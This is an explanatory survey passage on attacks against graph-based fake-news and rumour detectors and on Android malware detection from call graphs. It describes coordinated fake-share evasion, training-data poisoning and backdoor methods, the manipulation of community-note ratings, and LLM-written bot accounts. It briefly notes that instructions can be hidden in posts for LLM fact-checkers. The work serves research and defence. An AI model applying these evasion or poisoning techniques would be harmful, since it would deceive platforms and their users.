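Twitter's later work on false news seems to have involved a lot of manual labour. In 2022 its former head of security, Peiter Zatko, released a consultancy's report on that work. According to Just Security's *Whistleblower Documents Show Problems in Twitter's Handling of 'Election Integrity'* (2022), the consultants found that teams relied on "manual and outdated tools" and that staff needed at least five tools to label a single tweet. These findings don't rule out a detector running elsewhere in the company.

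X's repository for its recommendation system, *the algorithm*, lists models for detecting sexual or abusive content but no fake-news detector. That doesn't settle the question either, because Twitter said when it first released the code in 2023 that it had left out anything that would weaken its protection against bad actors.

### The claim that spread is hard to fake

Monti and colleagues list better resistance to attack among the advantages of judging news by how it spreads. They argue that an individual user generally cannot control how news spreads through a social network, so an attacker would have to manipulate the network itself, which is difficult in practice. A detector that reads the text is more exposed, because the publisher of a hoax writes every word and can imitate real news. Fabula also told customers on its homepage, which The Independent quoted, that it believed its approach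 was "far more resilient to adversarial attacks".

Monti and colleagues call this a conjecture. They did not test it, and they leave attacks to future research. Their argument is also about individual users, whereas someone with hundreds of accounts can choose whom they all follow, when they retweet and what their profiles say. The first two choices affect the estimated path of the story, and profiles supply one of the two most useful groups of features. Experiments with fake shares are needed to find out whether this is enough to fool a trained detector.

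### Platforms turn to crowd-written notes

The labels in this research came from professional fact-checkers, who now have a smaller role on the largest platforms. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme. It said that expert fact-checkers had their own biases and that too much content was being fact-checked, according to MPR News' *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (2025). When the switch to community notes began, Meta stopped adding new fact-check labels in the US, Social Media Today reported.

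The programme continues in other countries, where Meta may show a post to fewer people if fact-checkers rate it false. Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers for 2026 but reduced the funding, according to press reports cited in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. This is a 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content.

Meta's replacement, Community Notes, uses an algorithm that X had published for its own programme of the same name. Users who join as contributors write notes that add context to a post, with a link to a source. Other contributors rate each note as helpful or not. Meta publishes a note only if enough contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. The algorithm identifies these contributors from their past ratings. A published note does not reduce the number of people who see the post.

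Few proposed notes are published. Meta reported in September 2025 that it had published only about 6%. For X, the Oversight Board cites a study in which 8.3% of proposed notes were published, after an average of 26 hours. Another study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note found that X never showed users the note in 74% of cases.

### What this does to labels

Missing notes would be a serious problem for a platform that wanted to train a news detector on notes. If it labelled posts with a note as fake and all others as real, 74 of every 100 misleading posts like those in the study would enter the training data as real. A published note is also an uncertain sign of falsehood, since contributors can add context to opinions and to posts that are true but confusing. The delay in publishing notes would not be a serious problem if the model were retrained every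 few months, because labels could arrive a few days late and still be used.

Platforms could still take labels from fact-checkers' archives, as Monti and colleagues did. But with less money from Meta, fact-checkers may produce fewer verdicts. Fewer verdicts would also weaken community notes, because professional fact-checkers are among the sources that notes on X cite most often.

Control over the labels would also pass from editors to the ordinary users who write and rate the notes. The Oversight Board cites research on X which found that 5 to 20% of raters, acting strategically, could suppress helpful notes of their choice. On Meta's platforms, contributors can still change a note's status for two weeks after it appears, so a group could try to vote it down. If the platform then treated the post as real, the group would have flipped a training label without access to the platform's systems.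 The group could also alter the post's propagation graph by sharing it, which is the only one of these two attacks that would be possible if the labels came from fact-checkers.

To join Meta's notes programme, contributors need an account more than six months old and either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta admits them from a waiting list gradually and at random. Screening can fail, as Twitter found in 2021 just before it launched Birdwatch, the early version of its notes programme. Staff discovered that they had accepted a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to The Washington Post's *Twitter can't afford to be one of the world's most influential websites* (2022). Meta told the Oversight Board that it had so far detected no coordinated manipulation of its notes. The Board could not tell from Meta's information whether the safeguards would be adequate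 against a large campaign, and it expects AI tools to make it easier to create and run large numbers of accounts.

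## Fake sharing used against news detectors

Monti and colleagues only conjectured that the spread of a story is hard to fake. Other researchers have since simulated attackers who control some of the accounts. Well-chosen fake shares changed many of the detectors' verdicts, and in one study this took only a few hundred shares. But the researchers trained the detectors before the attack started, so these results concern evasion, and there is much less evidence on poisoning.

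### Bots, cyborgs and paid workers

In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues simulated a disinformation campaign on Twitter data. They used two graphs in which the nodes are users and news posts, and a link means that the user shared the post. A user's features summarise their past tweets, and a post's features summarise the text of the news. One graph uses stories that PolitiFact had checked and has 581 posts, 276,277 users and 1,074,890 shares. The other uses stories from Gossipcop, which checked celebrity news, and is about three times as large.

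The simulated attacker controls bots, "cyborgs" (accounts that a person registers and software partly runs) and paid workers. Real accounts from the data play these parts. On the PolitiFact graph the attacker has this budget:

| Kind of account | Who plays the part | Cost | Accounts | New shares each | New shares in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | users with one share | low | 100 | 1 | 100 |
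| Cyborgs | users with more than 10 shares | moderate | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Paid workers | users with more than 20 shares, all of real news | high | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The 350 new shares amount to about 0.03% of the existing ones. On Gossipcop the attacker has 1,600 accounts and 3,000 new shares, or about 0.1%.

An account can help a hoax directly by sharing it, as the clean-looking accounts did in the earlier averaging example. It can also help indirectly by sharing other stories. Suppose a bot shared the hoax last week and now shares a true story from a respected newspaper. In the first round of message passing, the true story changes the bot's representation, and in the second round the bot's representation changes the hoax's. The hoax gains no new sharers, so a moderator who watches only the hoax would notice nothing. Wang and colleagues consider this the more realistic attack and used it for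 their main results. Under their definitions, however, an indirect attack needs accounts that have already shared the hoax, while the paid workers have shared only real news, so it is unclear how the workers' new shares could reach a fake post.

The attacker sees the whole graph, including the labels, and knows which type of GNN the platform uses but not its parameters, so he trains a surrogate of the same type. A reinforcement-learning program for each kind of account then tries out new shares. Once every program has used up its budget, the reward for each target post is 1 if the surrogate misclassifies it and −1 otherwise. All the programs receive the same reward, which trains them to work together.

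### What a few hundred shares achieved

The tests cover three types of GNN. The graph convolutional network (GCN) gives neighbours fixed weights based on how many links they have. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GraphSAGE combines a node's own representation with a separate summary of its neighbours, such as their mean.

The table shows the share of fake posts that each detector classified as real after the attack. For comparison, it also shows results for an attack with the same budget that places links at random.

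| Detector | PolitiFact, random links | PolitiFact, learned attack | Gossipcop, random links | Gossipcop, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| GAT | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The GCN almost stopped working on PolitiFact, even when the attack used only cheap accounts. Bots alone had a success rate of 0.82, and cyborgs alone 0.91. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the GCN's weighted mean, which a few unusual neighbours can shift substantially. Against the GAT, no single kind of account exceeded 0.17. The combined attack reached 0.33, but it also used more shares.

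These rates overstate the effect of the attack because they include posts that the detector would have misjudged anyway. On PolitiFact, the GAT classified about 86% of posts correctly before the attack, so the error rate of 0.14 after random linking may mean that the random links had no effect. By the same reasoning, the learned attack added perhaps 20 percentage points of error. This estimate is rough because the 86% covers both real and fake posts. The PolitiFact test had only 62 target posts, so each verdict shifts the rate by at least 1.6 points.

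The attack succeeded more often on borderline fake posts, which the detector had scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Against the GAT on PolitiFact, its success rate was 0.33 on these posts and 0.18 on other fake posts. The higher rate equals the GAT's result in the table, so the main test may have used only borderline posts.

Widely shared posts were much harder to flip. In a separate test with 10 paid workers on PolitiFact and 50 on Gossipcop, the rates ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 for posts with fewer than 10 shares, but from 0.02 to 0.06 for posts with more than 100, even against the GCN. Some of the errors on widely shared posts would have happened without an attack, so the false shares probably changed very few of those verdicts. This fits the averaging example, in which each false share counts for less as more real people share the hoax.

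An attacker who protects one hoax may cause another of his hoaxes to be removed. *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that ranks messages by suspicion and removes those at the top. Suppose the platform removes the top three, and false shares push one hoax from second place to tenth. The message in fourth place then moves up to third, and the platform removes it instead. If that message is also the attacker's hoax, he may gain nothing. Suspicion also spreads along the links created by the false shares, so making one hoax look less suspicious can make the messages connected to it look more suspicious. Lyu and colleagues designed their attack to search for other people's messages that could take the hoax's place on the list.

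### Attacking without knowing the graph

Wang and colleagues left propagation graphs out of their tests. They thought an attack on them infeasible, because many accounts would have to share the hoax itself and simple checks for outliers would catch them. Zhu, Pan and colleagues tried it anyway in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*. Their attack, GAFSI, adds false shares to the platform's raw records. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector turns these records into a graph. He proceeds as follows:

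1. He trains one surrogate on propagation trees, where the story is the root and each share branches off from whatever it repeats. He trains another on a graph of users and news.
2. With the tree surrogate, he discards accounts whose past posts would do little to push the story towards the wrong verdict. From the rest he picks, one at a time, the account whose link to the story should most increase the error of the user–news surrogate.
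3. For each chosen account, he decides whether it should share the story itself or someone else's post about it.
4. He gives each new post text copied from an existing post, again choosing what should push the verdict furthest.

Zhu and colleagues ran the same attack against eight detectors that build four kinds of graph. The figures below give the share of fake stories that each detector classified as real. "Random" means that randomly chosen accounts shared the story.

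| Graph | Detector | PolitiFact: before | random | GAFSI | Gossipcop: before | random | GAFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and news | GCN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Users and news | GraphSAGE | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Users and news | GAT | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| News with sharers in common | DECOR-GCN | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
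| Propagation tree | UPFD-GCN | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Propagation tree | UPFD-SAGE | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Propagation tree | UPFD-GAT | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Two-way propagation tree | BiGCN | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

The four detectors that use propagation trees were no harder to attack than the others. Three of them missed more than 90% of the fake stories on PolitiFact, and all four missed most of those on Gossipcop.

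However, the budget was far larger than in the earlier study. GAFSI can add up to one fake share for each of a story's original sharers, so a story with 200 sharers can get 200 fake shares. The average story in Monti and colleagues' data had about 390 tweets and would need a similar number of fakes, although far fewer would be enough in the first hour. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks worked less well with smaller budgets and on widely shared stories. The number of sharers seemed to protect tree detectors less than it protected detectors that use the graph of users and news.

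As the random columns show, doubling a story's audience with randomly chosen accounts barely changed most of the results. GAFSI succeeded by choosing accounts with the right history, so the attacker needs more accounts to choose from than he uses. The surrogates may also have had an unrealistic advantage, because they appear to learn from the same labelled stories as the detectors.

Monti and colleagues' own detector has not been tested against fake sharing. It used follower links, profiles and the timing of retweets, so an attacker would have to fake those convincingly too. The tree detectors in the GAFSI study used the sharers' past posts or the text of the shares.

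When a detector reads the text of each share, its accuracy depends heavily on what the fake accounts write. In one test, BiGCN misjudged 12% of the PolitiFact stories before the attack, 14% when the fake accounts' posts were empty, 20% when they contained randomly copied text, and 91% when they contained chosen text.

### From evasion to poisoning

In the two-level problem described earlier, a poisoning attacker changes the graph that the platform trains on. Wang and colleagues assume that the platform trained its detector on the graph from before the attack, and Zhu and colleagues also train their detectors on clean data. Both studies therefore show evasion, and their success rates don't measure how much damage the same fake shares would do as training data.

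False shares can poison the detector only if they enter its training data. This happens automatically if the platform retrains on one large graph of users and posts. Getting them in is harder if the platform trains on a separate propagation graph for each story, because the attacker has to guess which stories it will use.

The stories also need labels, and correct labels may defeat the attacker's purpose. If fact-checkers rate the hoax as fake and the platform retrains the detector on it, the detector should learn to give less weight to shares from the well-behaved accounts that spread it. The same trick would then work less well. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (2025) uses this effect as a defence. Its attack, SI2AF, uses several cooperating agents to manipulate the part of the network around a story, and it beat earlier attacks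 by an average of 16.71%. Refining the detectors on networks that included these manipulations improved their robustness by an average of 41.54%.

A wrong label would help the attacker more. If the platform treats every unflagged post as real, a hoax that evades the detector is wrongly labelled real. Six such hoaxes would make up about 1% of the labels in a training set of 581 posts. Training only on fact-checked stories prevents this, unless the attacker can mislead the fact-checkers.

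The false shares must also stay in the data until the next training run, whereas evasion has to work only until the platform has judged the story, perhaps for a few hours. If the platform retrains twice a year, which might have been enough for Monti and colleagues' detector, it has months to find the fake accounts and delete their shares from the training data. The platform would have to delete them deliberately because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the record of a share may stay in the database after the user deletes it. Indirect attacks are also hard to filter out, since the suspicious activity is sharing true stories.

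*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures whether text planted on the web survives crawling, extraction and filtering to reach language models' training data. Public comments were a viable route, while automatically placed adverts were unlikely to get through. A news detector's data passes through different filters, so the result doesn't carry over, but the same kind of measurement would show how many false shares reach the detector's next training run.

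### Poisoning and backdoor experiments

Siciliano and colleagues studied a continually retrained detector that uses no graph, and showed how much it depends on labels. In place of news articles, they used 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, with those below 0.5 in one class and those above it in the other. The attacker wanted a true article classified as fake. One attack added examples that the model was very sure about, with their labels reversed. Another added exact copies of the target article with the wrong label.

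Siciliano and colleagues found that a linear model was more vulnerable to the confident examples. A quadratic model, which can curve to fit them, still classified the target correctly after 1,000 were added, but misclassified it when the mislabelled copies were added. Both attacks require someone to accept false labels. It would be difficult to get a fact-checker to rate copies of a true article as fake, but a platform that takes labels from user reports might do so unwittingly. Siciliano and colleagues planned to test graph neural networks later.

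*SpamDam* (2024) detects spam text messages and gathers its training examples from social media posts in which people report spam. Each report supplies both the example and its label, so an attacker can poison the training data by posting false reports, perhaps from hundreds of accounts, without access to the company's systems. The researchers simulated this by adding harmless-looking messages labeled as spam to the training data. A news detector that learned from user reports would have the same weakness.

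Researchers have also studied backdoors in rumour detectors that use propagation graphs. *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors* presents what it calls the first backdoor framework for these detectors. Someone who planted such a backdoor could later get chosen rumours past the detector by making them spread in the trigger pattern. In *Lurker*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2025) instead use a backdoor to help explain how a rumour detector reaches its verdicts. They start from the observation that popular rumours usually have an unusual propagation structure, especially early on.

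Backdoor studies often assume a powerful attacker. *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022), which tests detectors that use text and images, considers malicious developers who put triggers into training examples and label those examples "real". The damage grew with the size of the trigger and the share of examples that carried it. A developer can easily add triggers and set labels, but a person with fake accounts controls only the triggers and depends on someone else for the labels.

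Attackers may be able to get around that obstacle. *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, by Xu and Picek, explores backdoors that need no obviously mislabelled training examples. For news, an attacker might arrange for true stories to spread in an unusual pattern, wait for fact-checkers to confirm them, and later spread a hoax in the same pattern. The attacker would have to manipulate the spread of enough training stories before the platform selected them. A limited search found no published test of this on a news detector.

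### Accounts run by language models

The attacks above need many accounts with suitable histories, and language models make these easier to produce. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), older bots followed scripts and fixed rules, while newer ones write personal messages that fit the conversation. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can imitate how a person comments from only 5 to 10 examples, which an attacker could collect from public posts. Wang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both derive each user's features from that user's past posts, so a model that writes a plausible history could, in principle, produce the features an attack calls for.

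It is much less clear how many such accounts exist. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) refers to growing evidence that language models drive malicious bots. It also reports that when X began to show users' locations, several popular accounts that posted about American politics under American-sounding names turned out to be based in other countries. This shows that false identities can attract a large audience, but people rather than language models could have written those posts. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) describes a shift in research on attacks, from single false comments to coordinated manipulation of sharing, user identities and bots.

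Luo and colleagues published an attack in 2024 that uses a language model to write replies. In *SINCon*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated it against three GNN-based rumour detectors that analyse threads of replies and retweets. GPT-3.5 writes a message on the same broad topic as the rumour but as different from it in meaning as possible, and tries again if the similarity score is above 0.35. The attacker attaches the message to the most influential post in the thread and repeats the process until the detector classifies the rumour as a non-rumour or 50 messages have been added. Threads averaged 1,111 posts on Twitter and 816 on Weibo, a Chinese platform, so 50 replies are a much smaller addition than GAFSI's doubling.

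SINCon itself is a defence. It trains the detector on versions of each thread that hide either the most or the least influential 10% of messages, and pushes it to represent both versions alike. A few well-placed replies should then have less effect. The table shows accuracy when the attacker's surrogate was of the same type as the detector:

| Detector | Twitter: no attack | attack | attack with SINCon | Weibo: no attack | attack | attack with SINCon |
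|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGCN | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| GACL | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| GARD | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The attack targets only rumours, which make up half of the data. If these accuracies cover all threads, a result near 0.5 means that almost every rumour escaped detection. The attacker also doesn't need a surrogate model of the same type as the detector. Replies developed against GARD cut BiGCN's accuracy on Weibo to 0.56, further than replies developed against BiGCN itself did.

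Across all the combinations, SINCon raised accuracy under attack by an average of 16.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean data by about 1.4. However, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested only one attack, which picks its targets using the same influence score that SINCon uses in training. An attacker who knew about the defence could place the false replies differently. The attack is also a form of evasion, since the false replies arrive after training.

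### What a platform can do

Wang and colleagues recommend that platforms monitor all activity by accounts that share a suspicious story, including accounts with good records, because the indirect attack leaves the story's own list of sharers unchanged. They also suggest running several different detectors, since no type of GNN withstood all their attacks. GAFSI weakens the case for this somewhat, because the same false shares can fool detectors that build quite different graphs.

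Identifying the fake accounts would help against both evasion and poisoning. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) simulates accounts run by language models that cooperate in financial fraud. In one countermeasure, another language model summarises an account's recent posts and labels the account "benign" or "harmful", and the platform blocks those labelled harmful. A similar method might catch fake accounts that spread obvious hoaxes, but it would probably miss an account that shares only true stories to improve its record, since all its posts would be harmless.

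A platform could also rely less on what outsiders share. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* describes methods that simulate how a story might spread when few people have reacted to it yet, which is also when a few false shares have the most influence. Other systems don't use the propagation graph and instead have a language model judge the claim or search for evidence. An attacker can target these systems by hiding instructions to the model in the post or planting false evidence where the system will search. Fact2Fiction, an attack described in the same survey, tailors its false evidence to the way a fact-checking system breaks a claim into parts, so it can change the verdict without any fake shares.

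## Detecting Android malware from call graphs

A function call graph records which functions of a single program call which others, unlike a news detector's graph, which records what many users did. Several groups have trained GNNs on call graphs to recognise malware (malicious software) among apps for Android phones.

Antivirus products typically look for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. A malware author can evade a signature with small changes to the source code, because these can change the compiled program a great deal. *Better Call Graphs* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same changes have little effect on which functions call which, and this is the main argument for using call graphs.

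### From an app file to a graph

An Android app comes as an APK file, a zip archive that holds compiled code, resources such as images, and a manifest. The developer must use the manifest to declare the app's components and the permissions it requests, such as access to the camera.

In *Android Malware Detection using Large-scale Network Representation Learning*, Zhu, Li and Niu (2018) unpack the APK and convert the compiled code to smali, a text format that people can read. Smali shows each function as a separate block and each call as a line that names the function to run. A program can therefore build the call graph by reading the text without running the app, which is called static analysis. Running the app would show its real behaviour, but it takes much longer and misses anything the app does not do during the test.

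Take a made-up torch app that secretly copies the user's contacts to a server:

| Function | What it does | Functions it calls | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| onCreate | runs when the app opens | drawButton, sync | none |
| drawButton | shows the on/off button | none | none |
| switchLight | turns the light on or off | none | camera |
| sync | copies the contacts if the phone is on Wi-Fi | readContacts, send | none |
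| readContacts | reads the address book | none | contacts |
| send | sends data to a server | none | internet |

The graph has six nodes and four links. A real graph would also have nodes for the functions that Android provides. The sync function calls the other two functions only on Wi-Fi, but Zhu and colleagues would include both links because they ignore such conditions and record every call the code might make.

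No function in the app calls switchLight, because Android runs it when the user taps the button. Android apps contain many functions like this and have several entry points instead of a single main function. Zhu and colleagues found that existing tools for tracing these calls were slow and of little benefit for detecting malware, so they add an artificial node, dummyMain, and link it to every function. The torch app's graph then has seven nodes and ten links. In their data, the graphs averaged 9,590 nodes for malicious apps and 28,973 for clean ones.

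### One vector for the whole app

Each function needs features before message passing can start. Zhu and colleagues describe each function with a long list of zeros and ones that records its type, the permissions and hardware it needs, and the system events its component responds to. DummyMain gets the permissions that the manifest requests for the whole app.

The torch app needs only three numbers per function, one each for camera, contacts and internet. At the start, switchLight has (1, 0, 0), readContacts has (0, 1, 0), send has (0, 0, 1), and the other functions have only zeros. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out dummyMain, and each function adds its neighbours' numbers to its own, whether it calls them or they call it. After one round, sync has (0, 1, 1) and is the only function with a 1 for both contacts and internet.

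A legitimate address-book app may need the same two permissions, but it might use one function to show the contacts and an unrelated one to check for updates. After one round, none of its functions would have both the contacts and internet numbers. If training has produced an entry equal to contacts + internet − 1, with negative results set to zero, that entry is 1 for sync and 0 for every other function in either app. The sum over all functions is then 1 for the torch app and 0 for the address book, so it separates two apps that the contacts and internet permissions alone would not.

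Zhu and colleagues use a GCN, which learns many such entries. They add up the final representations $z_v$ of all the functions, and compute the probability $p$ that the app is malware:

$$z_G = \sum_{v} z_v, \qquad p = \sigma\big(\langle [z_G, x_G],\, u \rangle\big)$$

Here $x_G$ is dummyMain's original feature list, attached to the end of $z_G$, and $u$ holds the weights learned in training. The angle brackets mean multiplying each entry of the combined list by its weight and adding the results. As in FakeDetector, $\sigma$ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If $p$ is above 0.5, the model classifies the app as malware.

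As a side effect, dummyMain puts any two functions within two steps of each other, so every function receives information from every other after two rounds of message passing. The GCN gives these messages very little weight in an app with thousands of functions, because dummyMain has thousands of links.

### CGDroid and later detectors

Pengbin Feng and five colleagues presented another detector of this kind in *Android Malware Detection Based on Call Graph via Graph Neural Network* (2020). *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning*, by Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues (2023), calls it CGDroid. CGDroid describes each function by hand-picked properties, including the number of text constants, the number of call and jump instructions, and its associated permissions. Some of these properties reflect how a function works inside, which permissions alone do not. A GNN turns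 the graph into one vector for the app, and a small conventional neural network classifies the vector.

The researchers tested CGDroid on apps from the Drebin and AndroZoo collections. Bilot and colleagues report that its F1 score was 8% higher than a baseline's. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the detector flags). Bilot and colleagues do not name the baseline or give the F1 score itself, so the 8% gain is little help in judging how good the detector was.

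A year later the same six researchers changed the features. In *Android Malware Detection via Graph Representation Learning*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021) describe each function by its required permissions, a security level and the meaning of its smali instructions. They get these meanings by treating instructions as words in Word2Vec, a language-processing method that gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar surroundings. Their call graph is approximate, which keeps the analysis quick. They report better results than earlier detectors.

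In *Detecting and Categorizing Android Malware with Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Eckert and Zarras (2021) build an app's vector in similar stages. They turn each instruction into numbers, combine the instructions in each function, and then combine the functions along the call graph. They keep only the type of each instruction and drop the values it works on, so two instructions that call different functions can look identical. The links in the graph still record which functions they call.

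Feng later applied the approach to ordinary Java programs. In *BejaGNN* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the nodes are single instructions instead of functions, and links connect each instruction to those that can run next. Before training, the system removes variable definitions and replaces every number with the same placeholder so that it does not learn a programmer's habits. BejaGNN reached an F1 of 98.8% on about 4,000 programs. The result does not transfer directly to Android, partly because a Java program has one main function and an Android app has many entry points.

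### Very high scores on old malware

The scores on Android apps are similarly high:

| Detector | Malicious apps | Clean apps | Accuracy | Clean apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 5,560 | 5,877 | 99.7% | 0.09% |
| Xu and colleagues, simpler version | 45,592 | 90,313 | 99.7% | 0.4% |

Zhu and colleagues tested on a fifth of their apps, so their false-alarm rate of 0.09% means about one false alarm among 1,175 clean apps. A support vector machine, a standard classifier given the same kinds of features without the graph, wrongly flagged about 23. In a store with a million clean apps, even the 0.4% rate reported by Xu and colleagues would produce 4,000 false alarms.

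Zhu and colleagues also compared their detector with ten antivirus engines, but the results are hard to trust. They say every app in the clean set had passed all the engines, yet in their results four of the engines wrongly flagged more than half of these apps.

Xu and colleagues tested whether their detector could still find malware after seven kinds of obfuscation, which rewrites a program to make it harder to analyse without changing what it does. The detector found 86.6% of the malware that used reflection, a technique in which an app looks up a function by name while it runs, and at least 97% for each of the other kinds. However, Drebin, an older detector, had exactly the same detection rate in six of the seven tests. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* (2025) describes how Drebin uses flat lists of properties such as permissions and calls to Android functions. The call graph therefore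 added almost nothing in these tests, although resistance to obfuscation is one reason for using it.

### Where the apps and labels come from

Drebin's developers also released a malware collection under the same name, which Zhu and colleagues and many later researchers have used. It holds 5,560 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, in 179 families of related malware. It has no clean apps, so researchers add some from elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues took their clean apps from two websites, Apkpure and 360.com, and from a research project on commercial apps.

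Mixing sources lets a model learn differences unrelated to whether an app is malicious. The clean apps in Zhu and colleagues' data had three times as many functions as the malicious ones, and the model adds up the representations of an app's functions, so size alone could be a strong clue. Xu and colleagues also observe that clean apps tend to be larger. Age could be another clue if the clean apps were newer, as seems likely for a study published in 2018.

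The largest source is AndroZoo, with more than 25 million APKs copied from Google Play and other stores, including the Chinese stores AppChina and Anzhi. Hossain and colleagues put the share of malware at about 16%. An attacker can publish an app in one of these stores to get it into AndroZoo, and from there into a training set. Another repository, VirusShare, collects malware.

Nobody could check millions of apps by hand, so the labels usually come from VirusTotal, a public service that runs a file through about 70 antivirus engines. Hossain and colleagues count an app as malware if at least two engines flag it, and as benign if none does. They chose two because a single alarm may be a mistake, and a higher threshold would exclude malware that only specialised engines recognise. The program AVClass then reduces the engines' differing names for the malware to a type, such as adware, and a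 family.

These labels take much less work to produce than fact-checkers' verdicts on news, but they pass the engines' mistakes on to the model. If every engine misses a new kind of malware, the training data will label that malware benign. A test with labels from the same source cannot reveal the error, because repeating it counts as a correct answer.

### Duplicates and newer apps

Criminals often repackage an existing app with a new icon or name, and honest developers upload the same app to several stores, so many files have the same call graph. Hossain and colleagues found that duplicates made up about 40% of MalNet-Tiny, a popular set of 5,000 call graphs, and 41% of CICMalDroid, a set of 17,341 apps from 2018. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can simply recognise a graph it was trained on.

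To get cleaner data, they downloaded more than 125,000 APKs from AndroZoo and VirusShare and filtered them:

1. They removed apps that developers had compiled before 2017 and files smaller than 1 MB, which left about 60,000.
2. They extracted the call graphs and dropped those with fewer than 100 nodes, which left about 50,000.
3. They treated graphs as duplicates if they matched exactly on six measures, such as the numbers of nodes and links, and kept one copy of each. This left 10,057.

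The last step removed about four-fifths of the remaining graphs. Some near-copies probably survived, since adding even one function changes the number of nodes.

They then tested several classifiers on all three datasets. The task was to classify each app as benign or as a particular type of malware, with 5 possible classes in each of the older datasets and 26 in Better Call Graphs (BCG). The classifiers included GIN, another type of GNN, and random forests that used either app features alone, such as file size and requested permissions, or both these features and summary statistics of the call graph. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

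| Classifier | MalNet-Tiny | without duplicates | CICMalDroid | without duplicates | BCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8 | 73.2 | 91.3 | 84.9 | 72.6 |
| GIN | 89.8 | 80.8 | 92.7 | 85.1 | 72.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 76.5 | 65.1 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 59.7 |
| Random forest, app features | 78.8 | 74.8 | 90.8 | 85.0 | 74.8 |
| Random forest, all features | 89.6 | 83.8 | 93.0 | 88.1 | 77.1 |

Removing duplicates lowered every score by 4 to 11 percentage points, which casts doubt on earlier results on the same data. For example, *Graph Neural Network-based Android Malware Classification with Jumping Knowledge* (Lo, Layeghy and colleagues, 2022) used GraphSAGE on MalNet-Tiny, and Bilot and colleagues list its F1 as 94%.

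On BCG, always answering "benign" would be right 59.5% of the time, so GraphSAGE had learned almost nothing. A random forest that did not use the call graph beat all three GNNs. *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection* likewise reports mixed results on whether deep learning outperforms older methods. However, Hossain and colleagues gave their GNNs only statistics about the number of links around each function. Feng's and Zhu's detectors might have done better because they also use permissions and, in Feng's case, information about what the code does.

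The drop is much larger in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each type of malware. The best classifier scored about 92% on CICMalDroid with duplicates and 19% on BCG. Macro-F1 measures how well the classifier identifies each type, not how much malware it catches, and it gives every type equal weight. Nine of the 26 types in BCG have fewer than ten apps, which leaves one or two of each for testing. Some types also overlap. When the engines' votes are tied, AVClass's labels produce a mixed type such as "adware and trojan", and confusing it with plain adware counts as a full error. Hossain and colleagues do not report how well the models separate malware from benign apps on BCG, which is what an app store would most want to know.

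Hossain and colleagues also tested how the age of apps affects accuracy. When they trained the random forest with all features on older apps and tested it on newer ones, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 60.4%. In another test, they split BCG at the end of April 2022 and trained and tested within each half. Accuracy was 89.8% on the older half and 66.7% on the newer one, which they take as evidence that recent apps are harder to classify.

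The mix of apps could also explain this, as they acknowledge. Benign apps made up 84.9% of the older test set but only 32.7% of the newer one. The random forest was therefore just 5 percentage points better than always answering "benign" on the older set, but 34 points better on the newer one. Its macro-F1 did fall, from 19.8% to 16.3%, but the older figure varied by about 3 points between runs.

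BCG may also let models use an app's age as a clue. All but 52 of its 3,949 apps from 2021 are benign, so a model that recognised code from that year could label every such app benign and nearly always be right. The older MalNet collection, the source of MalNet-Tiny, has a similar flaw. In the part that Hossain and colleagues examined, about 1% of the apps date from after 2016, and all of these are benign.

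Malware changes, but these tests cannot show how fast detectors lose accuracy. Each retraining would depend on new samples from the app stores and new verdicts from the antivirus engines.

### Graphs that link apps to one another

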